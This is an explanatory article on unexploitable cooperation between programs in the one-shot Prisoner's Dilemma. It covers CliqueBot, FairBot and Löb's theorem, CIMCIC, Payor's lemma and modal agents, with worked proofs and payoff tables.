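# Unexploitable cooperation between programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

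## What does it mean for a program to be unexploitable?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. In a program game, the players submit computer programs that choose the moves for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it outputs a move. Researchers call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Some unexploitable programs can cooperate with each other, even in a single play.

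Economists and decision theorists began this work in the 1980s, and logicians and AI researchers have since taken it up. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer write in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that program games can model AI agents, institutions that are transparent to each other, and commitments. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the more everyday example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities. The charity could publish the system's source code, and the others could read it before making their own decisions.

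### The game without programs

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the payoffs below, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T (temptation) for the payoff of defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. All the examples that follow use T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

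Howard listed three arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Defection also guarantees at least 1, while cooperation may yield 0. The third argument, which Howard thought the most powerful, is dominance. Row gets one unit more by defecting whether Column cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0), so Row doesn't need to know anything about Column.

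There is also an old argument for cooperating, which Howard traced to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in 1966. Two fully rational players in identical positions will reason identically and so make the same move, and both do better if that move is to cooperate. The argument's weakness is its premise that the players are alike in the relevant way. People can rarely check this about each other, but programs can if they can read each other's code. Howard replaced the players with programs to make the argument precise without having to assume anything about rationality. He credited the suggestion to the economist Ken Binmore, who had proposed studying players with their Gödel numbers (numerical encodings of their algorithms) written on their foreheads.

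### The program game

X(Y) denotes the move that program X outputs when it receives the source code of program Y. When one player submits X and the other submits Y, the first player's move is X(Y), the second player's is Y(X), and the payoff table gives each player's payoff. Tennenholtz (2004) named the solution concept in *Program Equilibrium*. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the opponent's program stays the same. It is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the strategies are programs.

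Every program must produce a move, since two programs that wait for each other would leave the game without an outcome. Tennenholtz handled this by writing programs in a small language without loops, so that each one halts, and by assigning a very bad payoff to any player who submits a faulty program. Howard imagined either a limit on running time or a rule that every program must eventually stop. The choice matters little here, because the programs in this section only compare two texts.

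The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always outputs C, and DefectBot always outputs D. If players could choose only between these two, they would be playing the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same dominance argument would lead to the same bad outcome, mutual defection. The game changes when a program's move can depend on its opponent's source code.

### CliqueBot

The oldest program that uses this possibility cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Howard called it MIRROR, and Tennenholtz wrote it as a single conditional statement. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) called it CliqueBot, now its usual name, because it cooperates only within the clique of its own copies. Its results against the two simple programs are as follows, again with Row's payoff first:

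| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Tennenholtz's proof that two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium is short. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1. So cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two DefectBots are also an equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 against a DefectBot.

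The dominance argument still holds when the opponent's move is fixed, since defecting then yields one unit more than cooperating. But in the program game, a player chooses a program before the opponent's program moves, and that move may depend on the player's choice. For example, a player facing CliqueBot earns 2 by submitting CliqueBot but only 1 by submitting DefectBot.

Howard illustrated this with an imaginary tournament of ten players, five with CliqueBot and five with DefectBot, who each play every other player once. Each CliqueBot earns 2 from each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. Each DefectBot earns 1 from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. A lone CliqueBot among nine DefectBots would also end with 9, so it loses nothing by being the only one of its kind. If there were two CliqueBots, both would finish ahead of the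 DefectBots.

Several people found this program independently. Just before his paper was printed, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had established the result in an unpublished 1984 article. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore, whose exchange of Gödel numbers had set up the problem, rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Tennenholtz came to the program from research on software agents that act for users on the internet. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong later worked out the idea again. *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*, a post, describes how its writer came across Tennenholtz's paper by accident.

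Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, similar to those for repeated games. In any finite game, the payoffs that players can obtain in program equilibrium are exactly the feasible ones that give each player at least as much as the others could hold that player to. His construction generalises CliqueBot. Each player submits a program that plays its part in an agreed outcome if all the submitted texts match, and otherwise punishes the player whose text is different.

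### How a program can know its own text

In Tennenholtz's setup, the computer stores both programs as files, and a program can have the computer compare them. Howard's programs receive only the opponent's text, so CliqueBot needs another way to obtain its own. It can't contain a full copy of its text, because the program would then be longer than the copy.

Howard's solution splits the program into a set of instructions and a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. Roughly, the instructions are to check that the opponent's program consists of the quoted text, followed by the same text in quotation marks, and nothing else. Only the program doing the checking has this form. The program uses the quoted text twice, to check both the opponent's instructions and the opponent's quotation, so the text can describe a program longer than itself.

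He also printed a working version in BASIC. Its 37 lines consist of 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a closing END. The program goes through the stored lines twice. On the first pass, it compares them with the opponent's first 18 lines. On the second, it puts the word DATA in front of each and compares them with the opponent's next 18. If anything doesn't match, the program prints "Different Program" and stops.

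The same trick works in other languages and other games because of the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Harvey Mudd College's *Recursion Theorem; Other Models of Computation* (2010) gives a version of it in which, for any machine R that takes two inputs, there is a machine S that takes one input x and outputs R(x, ⟨S⟩), where ⟨S⟩ is the description of S. To get CliqueBot, let R(x, y) output C if x and y are the same text and D otherwise. Then S outputs C exactly when its input is its own description. Any program in a program game can therefore refer to its own source code, even if it isn't given a copy. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart for logical formulas, and Barasz and colleagues call both "quining".

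### The definition

Barasz and colleagues call a program X *unexploitable* if there is no program Y such that X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. In other words, X never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot has this property.

With the payoffs above, this definition has two equivalent forms. X gets the sucker's payoff of 0 only when it cooperates and its opponent defects, so an unexploitable program always earns at least 1, the same guarantee that plain defection has according to Howard's second argument. That outcome is also the only one in which X earns less than its opponent, so an unexploitable program never scores below its opponent.

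In the ordinary game, the only way to have this guarantee is to defect. In the program game, a program can have it and still cooperate, as long as its cooperation depends on something in the opponent's code that determines the opponent's move. A match of the full text is enough, but a weaker sign may not be. Howard discusses a thought experiment from evolutionary biology in which a gene gives its carriers both a green beard and a tendency to help others who have one. Mutants that grow the beard but don't help can exploit this arrangement. CliqueBot avoids this problem because the label it looks for is the whole program, so any opponent with the label behaves the same way. Oesterheld told Filan that, as he remembered it, many programs in a tournament around 2014 looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and the winner contained those words but defected.

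The definition of "unexploitable" only concerns what happens to X, and places no limit on what X does to others. CliqueBot, for example, gets 3 from every CooperateBot it meets and leaves it with 0. The definition doesn't address whether a good program should do this.

Being unexploitable also doesn't guarantee a high score. DefectBot is unexploitable and never scores below its opponent in a game, but it finished four points behind CliqueBot in Howard's tournament. Barasz and colleagues give a short proof that no program can do as well as possible against every opponent. Take any program X, and let Y be the program that cooperates with everything except X. Against Y, X earns at most 1, while every other program earns at least 2, so X isn't the best choice against Y. Some opponents similarly favor even DefectBot. For example, a program that cooperates only with DefectBot gives it 3 and gives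 CliqueBot 1.

Whether a program is unexploitable also depends on which opponents are allowed. If the rules excluded every program that ever defects, CooperateBot would be unexploitable. The definition is demanding because Y can be any program that an opponent could submit, including one written solely to exploit X.

### Why unexploitable programs are equilibria

A program is unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to a different program. A deterministic program that cooperates with its own copies is unexploitable exactly when two copies of it form a program equilibrium.

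*Claim.* Let X be a deterministic program with X(X) = C. Then (X, X) is a program equilibrium if and only if X is unexploitable.

*Proof.* When both players submit X, each earns 2. Suppose first that X is unexploitable, and let one player switch to some program Y. If X(Y) = D, the switching player earns 1 or 0. If X(Y) = C, then Y(X) = C as well, because X never cooperates with a defector, and the switching player earns 2. No switch earns more than 2, so (X, X) is an equilibrium. Now suppose that X is exploitable. Then there is a Y with X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D, and a player who switches to that Y earns 3. So (X, X) is not an equilibrium. ∎

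The proof depends only on the facts that 3 is the only payoff above 2 and that a player can earn 3 only by defecting against a cooperator. It holds for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs with T > R > P > S. The same reasoning, applied to each player in turn, shows that if two different programs X and Y cooperate with each other, then (X, Y) is a program equilibrium exactly when both are unexploitable. CooperateBot is exploitable, so a pair of CooperateBots is not an equilibrium. Each earns 2, and either player could earn 3 by switching to DefectBot.

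The condition X(X) = C can't be dropped. Howard described two programs, call them V and W, each written to cooperate with the other but not with its own copy. Suppose each defects against every program except its partner. Then both are unexploitable, and (V, W) is an equilibrium with payoffs of 2 each. But when both players submit V, they defect and earn 1 each, and either could get 2 by switching to W. So (V, V) is not an equilibrium, even though V is unexploitable.

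The equivalence fails for programs that randomise. Suppose a version of CliqueBot cooperates unconditionally one time in a hundred and otherwise compares texts as usual. Two copies always cooperate and earn 2 each. DefectBot exploits this version one time in a hundred, so the program isn't strictly unexploitable. But a player who switches to DefectBot averages only 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, and no other switch earns more than 2, so the pair is still an equilibrium. A small chance of being exploited is worth accepting in designs that run the opponent's code. For programs without randomness, proving that X cooperates with its copy and never with a defector also proves that two copies of X are in equilibrium.

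### What exact matching costs

CliqueBot is as safe as DefectBot and does better against copies of itself, but it cooperates only with exact copies. In the two versions below, `my_source` stands for the program's own text, obtained by quining.

```
# Version A
if opponent_source == my_source: return C
else: return D
```

```
# Version B
# Cooperate with copies.
if opponent_source == my_source: return C
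else: return D
```

A and B have the same instructions and differ only in the comments at the top. When they meet, A finds that B's text doesn't match its own and defects. B does the same, and each earns 1. Howard saw this problem at once and pointed out that adding a few spaces to one line of his BASIC program would produce a new type that cooperates only with its own copies. Oesterheld gave Filan another example, in which one author writes "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if different, defect, else cooperate".

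In Howard's tournament, ten copies of version A earn 18 points each. With five copies of A and five of B, every program earns 13, five points fewer, because the two versions differ by one comment. If ten authors write ten slightly different versions, all the programs defect and earn 9 points each, the same as ten DefectBots. This happens even though every author understood the problem and submitted an unexploitable program that can cooperate.

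Authors who can talk beforehand can agree on a text and each submit it. Oesterheld worries about programs that people write independently, perhaps at different times and for more complicated tasks than this one. The folk theorem doesn't help, since its equilibria also depend on matching texts. Cooper and colleagues call these equilibria very brittle.

One way to loosen the comparison is to strip out comments and spaces first. This would make A and B match, but it wouldn't help the two authors who arranged their conditions differently. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two otherwise different programs could still recognise each other. Another option is a list of approved programs, but a list can destroy the safety that made CliqueBot attractive. Suppose a new program, L, has the text of A on its list. When L meets A, L finds A on the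 list and cooperates. A compares L's text with its own, finds a difference, and defects, so L gets 0. To prevent this, Barasz and colleagues require every program on the list to cooperate with the program that carries the list. They object that someone must then do all the relevant reasoning in advance, outside the program.

Two requirements remain, which Howard had already considered together. A program should be unexploitable, and it should cooperate with a wide range of opponents. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. DefectBot is unexploitable but never cooperates, while CooperateBot achieves mutual cooperation with every program that cooperates with it but is exploited by the rest. CliqueBot is unexploitable but cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

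The second demand, cooperating with a wide range of opponents, has no exact definition, unlike unexploitability. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers still treat robustness (cooperation that survives harmless differences between programs) as an intuition and have no formal solution concept for it. Researchers do broadly agree that an opponent's behaviour should matter more than the exact text of its code. The FairBot of Barasz and colleagues therefore searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, instead of checking whether the two programs' texts match.

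## How can a program cooperate with opponents that are written differently?

FairBot cooperates with any opponent that it can prove will cooperate with it, even one whose text differs from its own. The outcome is harder to work out when the opponent is also a FairBot, because each program's move then depends on what it can prove about the other's. A theorem of mathematical logic determines what happens in this case.

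### Proofs about programs

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a list line by line. The axioms and rules make up a formal system. The standard one for arithmetic is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers, addition and multiplication.

PA can also describe programs. If every text is assigned a number, as Binmore suggested for the players' algorithms, a program's steps become calculations with numbers. So "X(Y) = C" is a statement of arithmetic. If X outputs C when it receives Y, PA can prove this, because a proof can follow the computation step by step. Often there is a shorter proof. For example, DefectBot's only instruction is enough to prove that it defects against every opponent.

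The notation PA ⊢ p means that PA proves the statement p. Proofs are texts too, so "p has a proof in PA" is itself a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write as □p. The arrow in p → q means "if p, then q", and p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. Three rules hold for □:

- *Necessitation.* If PA ⊢ p, then PA ⊢ □p. Once there is a proof of p, PA can verify that it is one.
- *Distributivity.* PA ⊢ □(p → q) → (□p → □q). A proof of "if p, then q" and a proof of p combine into a proof of q.
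- *Internal necessitation.* PA ⊢ □p → □□p. This is necessitation again, now as a theorem of PA.

If PA is consistent, it can't prove □p → p for every statement p, so PA ⊢ □p → p isn't a fourth rule. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, and if it is sound, every statement of the form □p → p is true. But when p is a contradiction, written ⊥, the statement □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA can't prove this claim unless PA is inconsistent.

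PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues use DefectBot to illustrate the difference. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it can't prove that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so ruling out even one proof would establish that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. PA+1 can immediately prove that PA contains no such proof.

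### FairBot

```
# FairBot, given the source code of Y
if PA proves "Y(FairBot) = C": return C
else: return D
```

FairBot refers to itself in the statement it tries to prove, and it can obtain its own text by quining, as CliqueBot does. No program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, because PA is sound. If FairBot cooperates with a program Y, then PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot, so Y does cooperate.

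If Y always halts, the argument only requires that PA is consistent. If Y defected against FairBot, PA could prove this by following Y's computation, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that Y cooperates.

The search in the code above has no limit, so it might never stop. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating programs as formulas of arithmetic, which "cooperate" if they are true and "defect" if they are false. The rest of this section does the same, except where it mentions a limit. A program that someone could run has to stop searching at some proof length and defect if it hasn't found a proof, but Critch (2016) proved that programs with such limits can still cooperate with each other.

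Most of FairBot's games against the simple programs are easy to work out. It defects against DefectBot. CliqueBot defects against FairBot because their texts differ, so FairBot defects too and each gets 1. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could earn 3 by defecting.

### The puzzle of FairBot against itself

Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. By the definition of FairBot, p is true if and only if PA proves p. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this. If PA proves p, both copies find the proof and cooperate. If PA doesn't prove p, both searches fail and both copies defect.

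In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks whether DUPOC(k) would cooperate with a copy of itself. DUPOC(k) is a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the search would end without finding a proof and the program would defect. The most common reason was an apparent regress. To prove that its copy cooperates, FairBot would have to prove that the copy proves that FairBot cooperates, and so on, which would seem to make the proof infinitely long.

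The prediction is wrong. There is a finite proof, and the two copies cooperate.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955.

*Theorem.* If PA ⊢ □p → p, then PA ⊢ p.

PA can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" only when it can prove p. Gödel's result follows when p is a contradiction (⊥), because if PA could prove □⊥ → ⊥, it would also prove ⊥.

Löb's theorem usually limits what a formal system can prove about itself, but here it lets two copies of FairBot cooperate. Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its copy cooperates, so □p → p is provable in PA from FairBot's code. Löb's theorem then gives PA ⊢ p. Both copies find a proof of p, so they cooperate and each earns 2.

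The proof of the theorem also shows what is wrong with the regress argument. The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to its own provability: "If this sentence has a proof, then p." The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists, with PA ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p). Assume PA ⊢ □p → p.

1. PA ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ → p), which is one half of the definition of Ψ.
2. PA ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → p), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
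3. PA ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □p), from line 2 by distributivity.
4. PA ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ, by internal necessitation.
5. PA ⊢ □Ψ → □p, from lines 3 and 4.
6. PA ⊢ □Ψ → p, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. PA ⊢ Ψ, because line 6 is the other half of the definition.
8. PA ⊢ □Ψ, from line 7 by necessitation.
9. PA ⊢ p, from lines 6 and 8. ∎

Since Ψ refers to itself, the proof doesn't need to go through "A proves that B proves that A proves" level by level. FairBot only has to search through proofs until it reaches this one, so Löb's theorem doesn't need to be programmed into it.

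Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, brought this argument to program games in 2010. In his post *AI cooperation in practice*, he described a program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. He thought it would return 1, but warned that he had studied the subject for only four days and that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. The proof, which he put on the site's wiki, follows Löb's in twelve steps and adds a length limit to each proof it mentions. Barasz and colleagues credit him with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, in a later unpublished draft.

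### Two FairBots by different authors

So far, p has described both players' moves, because the players were copies. To answer the possible objection that this only repeats CliqueBot's result with more effort, Barasz and colleagues give a second proof that does not rely on the programs being the same.

Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two separately written programs. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

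1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, and PA can verify this from their source code.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and". This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can add one step to get a proof of A, or one step to get a proof of B.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
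5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem. ∎

The programs' texts matter only in line 1, because PA must be able to derive each program's rule from its code. Comments, variable names and the order of the conditions can all differ. In Howard's tournament, ten differently written FairBots would earn 18 points each, twice as much as ten differently written CliqueBots would.

The proof also works for opponents that aren't FairBots. FairBot₁ satisfies □B → A whatever program it meets, so the opponent only has to satisfy □A → B. FairBot therefore cooperates with every program that PA can prove cooperates whenever FairBot provably cooperates with it.

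### Why the result is cooperation

FairBot's definition also seemed to allow mutual defection, but only a proof of cooperation brings about what it proves, because FairBot doesn't look for proofs of defection. It defects when there is no proof of cooperation, and PA can't prove that there is none because, as with DefectBot, showing that even one statement has no proof would establish that PA is consistent.

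The same argument can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of up to k characters that its opponent defects. They prove that, because a proof of defection leads to defection, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other for large k. Each copy gets 1, while DUPOC(k) gets 2 against its own copy, even though CUPOD(k) looks more generous.

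Several readers of Slepnev's post confused what is true of the programs with what the programs can prove. The post's second puzzle concerned two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that both will make the same move. This test differs from FairBot's but is safe for the same reason. One reader argued that if both proof searches failed, both programs would defect and so make the same move, and that each program should therefore deduce this and cooperate. Slepnev replied that two moves can be equal without either program having a proof that they are. He also pointed out that a program with the reader's extra rule would always cooperate, which makes it easy to exploit.

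### How different can the programs be?

Slepnev imagined one of his two programs as an AI built by humans and the other as an alien machine made of crystal. According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and different ways of encoding texts as numbers. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, including systems that contradict each other.

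Their example pairs a FairBot that uses PA+1 with one that uses PA+¬Con(PA), which is PA with the added axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. That axiom is false, but adding it doesn't lead to a contradiction, because PA can't refute it. The two systems contradict each other on whether PA is consistent, but both contain all of PA. Let □ still refer to proofs in PA, and let A and B be the statements that the first and second programs cooperate, respectively. If PA proves B, PA+1 also proves B, and the first program cooperates. If PA proves A, PA+¬Con(PA) also proves A, and the second program cooperates. So □B → A and □A → B hold as before, PA can prove both, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

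The programs therefore need a common system S to which Löb's theorem applies. Each program's own system must prove everything that S proves, and S must be able to prove this, along with the rule that each program follows. Here, S is PA. Two programmers who never talked could plausibly both have chosen systems that contain PA, since almost any system strong enough for ordinary mathematics does.

Cooperation and safety make different demands, however. The FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA) has an unsound system, and it is exploitable. Consider an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates with it, and the opponent defects. (Someone could implement this opponent only as a search for a contradiction that never ends. Against programs that always halt, a consistent system is enough for safety, as shown above.)

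The strength of the system can also matter. For example, an opponent might cooperate if and only if PA is consistent. This opponent does cooperate, but PA can't prove it, while PA+1 can. So a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with it, and one that uses PA defects. The example is contrived, but the post *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) treats this sensitivity as a real weakness. If someone is confident that two systems are sound, the choice between them shouldn't matter much, yet it can decide whether programs that rely on Löb's theorem cooperate.

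### Proving a conditional instead

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. A player might instead care whether the opponent will cooperate *if* the player does. Critch and colleagues define a program that tests for this, called CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"). CIMCIC cooperates if and only if it can prove A → B, where A is the statement that CIMCIC cooperates and B is the statement that its opponent does.

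CIMCIC is unexploitable. If it cooperates, it has a proof that its cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation. The proof system is sound, so this implication is true, and since CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent does too.

Löb's theorem also shows that two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. A proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines into a proof that either one's cooperation implies the other's, which is what each program needs in order to cooperate. So □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and by Löb's theorem both cooperate. The same reasoning applies when CIMCIC meets FairBot. Critch and colleagues prove both results for programs with large enough limits on proof length.

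A → B is true whenever A is false, but CIMCIC never cooperates for that reason, because PA cannot prove that CIMCIC defects if PA is consistent. If PA did prove this, it would also prove A → B, and CIMCIC would respond by cooperating. PA would then also prove that CIMCIC cooperates, since this follows from the proof of A → B and CIMCIC's code, and that would contradict the proof that CIMCIC defects.

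When proof length is unlimited, CIMCIC's test is equivalent to FairBot's. If PA proves A → B, then PA can verify that this proof exists, conclude from CIMCIC's code that A is true, and derive B. Conversely, if PA proves B, it also proves A → B. So CIMCIC cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. The conditional describes the reason for cooperating more naturally, but it doesn't let any more opponents pass.

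### Payor's lemma

James Payor wanted to avoid Löb's theorem for a related reason. In the discussion of Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), he said that programs should cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, and he thought Löb's proof was a poor model of that. To end the loop of mutual checking after one step, he proposed that a program examine its opponent's code on the assumption that, whenever the opponent checks whether the program cooperates, the answer is yes.

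Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) first considers CIMCIC's test, A → B, where A and B again stand for the program's own cooperation and the opponent's. Payor finds this test flawed because an opponent like FairBot responds to a proof of A, and A might in principle be true without having a proof. Payor therefore replaced A with □A. The three tests are as follows.

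| Program | Cooperates if and only if PA proves | In words |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | B | The opponent cooperates. |
| CIMCIC | A → B | If I cooperate, so does the opponent. |
| Payor's program | □A → B | If I provably cooperate, the opponent cooperates. |

When Payor's program meets its own copy, A and B are the same statement, x. The program's code guarantees that □(□x → x) → x, which is the premise of the lemma that Critch named after Payor.

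*Lemma.* If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

*Proof.*

1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x). If x is true, then "if □x, then x" is true as well.
2. PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. PA ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5. ∎

Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) interprets these lines in terms of a group of people, where x is the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that the group will cooperate if it has verified that it will. The premise is that the group cooperates if it has verified that it is trustworthy. The group is trustworthy (line 4) and has verified this (line 5), so by the premise it cooperates.

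The argument also works for two separately written programs. Suppose each uses Payor's test on the other.

1. PA ⊢ □A → □(□B → A), for the same reason as line 2 above.
2. PA ⊢ □(□B → A) → B, from the second program's code.
3. PA ⊢ □A → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ □(□A → B), from line 3 by necessitation.
5. PA ⊢ A, from line 4 and the first program's code.
6. PA ⊢ B, from lines 3 and 5, since PA ⊢ □A by necessitation. ∎

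The first program searches for a proof of line 3, which takes only a few steps to derive. The program is also unexploitable. If it cooperates, PA proves □A → B. PA can verify that proof and the program's code, so it also proves A, then □A, and then B. Since PA is sound, B is true.

Neither proof uses Löb's theorem, internal necessitation or a specially constructed sentence like Ψ. The self-reference comes from the programs instead. Löb's theorem applies to any statement p for which PA proves □p → p, and its proof has to construct a self-referring sentence. Payor's lemma starts from a statement x that already refers to its own provability, because the program's code does. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this approach and about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

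He used the lemma for groups of more than two. Let E be the statement that every member of a group cooperates, and let each member cooperate if it can prove □E → E. If they all find such a proof, they all cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E, and the lemma gives E. Critch states the theorem for three programs that may use different extensions of PA, where □E means that all three systems prove E.

This group test is less robust than FairBot's when the members use different proof systems. One commenter on Critch's post noticed that a member would also cooperate if it could prove that E has no proof, because □E → E is then trivially true. The reply was that, by Löb's theorem, no system can prove this about itself. But a stronger system can prove it about a weaker one. Suppose □E requires a proof in both PA and PA+1, and one member searches in PA+1, while the other is supposed to use PA but submits DefectBot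 instead. PA then proves that E is false. PA+1 can therefore prove that PA has no proof of E, so the first member's test succeeds and it cooperates with DefectBot. This can't happen if everyone uses PA.

It isn't clear how far Payor's constructions depart from Löb's theorem. Inside PA, the theorem implies that □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent, so the lemma's premise is equivalent to Löb's. Payor's program, like CIMCIC, also cooperates exactly when PA proves B. In comments on his post, Payor wrote that the mechanism resembles Löb's theorem more than he had thought, and he showed how to derive the theorem from a statement X that satisfies X ↔ □(X → A), which is the definition of CIMCIC when A is the opponent's move.

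The difference between Payor's lemma and Löb's theorem is clearer outside PA. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma needs only necessitation and distributivity, so it holds for many notions of □ besides provability. Löb's theorem doesn't extend well to a program that is very confident of p but has no proof, because a program can think its beliefs about p are probably accurate without thinking p is likely. *Comparing Payor & Löb* presents the lemma as a better starting point for programs that reason with probabilities, but doesn't give a decision procedure for them.

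## How can one work out what two proof-based programs will do?

Each match in the previous section needed its own proof, and finding the right statement to apply Löb's theorem to took some ingenuity. For a large class of programs, which Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, there is a mechanical method. Anyone with the formulas of two modal agents can use it to work out both moves in a few lines, without searching for a proof.

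### Modal agents

One formula contains everything that FairBot's move depends on. For every opponent Z,

FairBot(Z) = C ↔ □[Z(FairBot) = C],

where ↔ means "if and only if". More generally, a program X is a modal agent if it has a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C).

The formula φ can combine the statements in brackets using □ and the ordinary connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if … then"), but each of these statements must be inside a □. Y₁ to Yₙ are a fixed list of simpler modal agents. So X's move can depend only on what PA proves about the opponent's moves against X and against these simpler agents.

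A modal agent's rank defines "simpler" precisely. The formula of a rank 0 agent mentions only the opponent's move against that agent. A rank 1 agent's formula can also mention the opponent's moves against rank 0 agents. In general, an agent's formula can mention the opponent's moves against other agents only if those agents have lower rank. This rules out an endless chain in which X's formula refers to Y and Y's formula refers back to X.

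FairBot has rank 0. So do CooperateBot and DefectBot, whose formulas are ⊤ (always true) and ⊥ (always false). PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, has rank 1.

CIMCIC and Payor's program are also modal agents, although CIMCIC's test, "if I cooperate, so does the opponent", mentions its own move, which the definition seems to rule out. Barasz and colleagues prove that a formula may mention the agent's own move as long as that mention is also inside a □, since there is always an equivalent formula that doesn't mention it. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 is a modal agent too, because "PA+1 proves B" amounts to □(¬□⊥ → B), where ¬ means "not".

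### Why there is exactly one outcome

Suppose X and Y are modal agents of rank 0. Let A be the statement that X cooperates with Y, and B the statement that Y cooperates with X. Their formulas give A ↔ φ_X(B) and B ↔ φ_Y(A). Substituting the second into the first leaves an equation with one unknown, A ↔ φ_X(φ_Y(A)). For two FairBots, this is A ↔ □□A.

Without the □, such equations can have more than one solution or none. If each program cooperates exactly when the other does, then A ↔ B, which both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy. If X copies Y's move while Y does the opposite of what X does, then A ↔ B and B ↔ ¬A, and no pair of moves satisfies both. Barasz and colleagues note that an earlier method by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, for strategies that respond directly to each other's output, gives several outcomes or none in many interesting cases.

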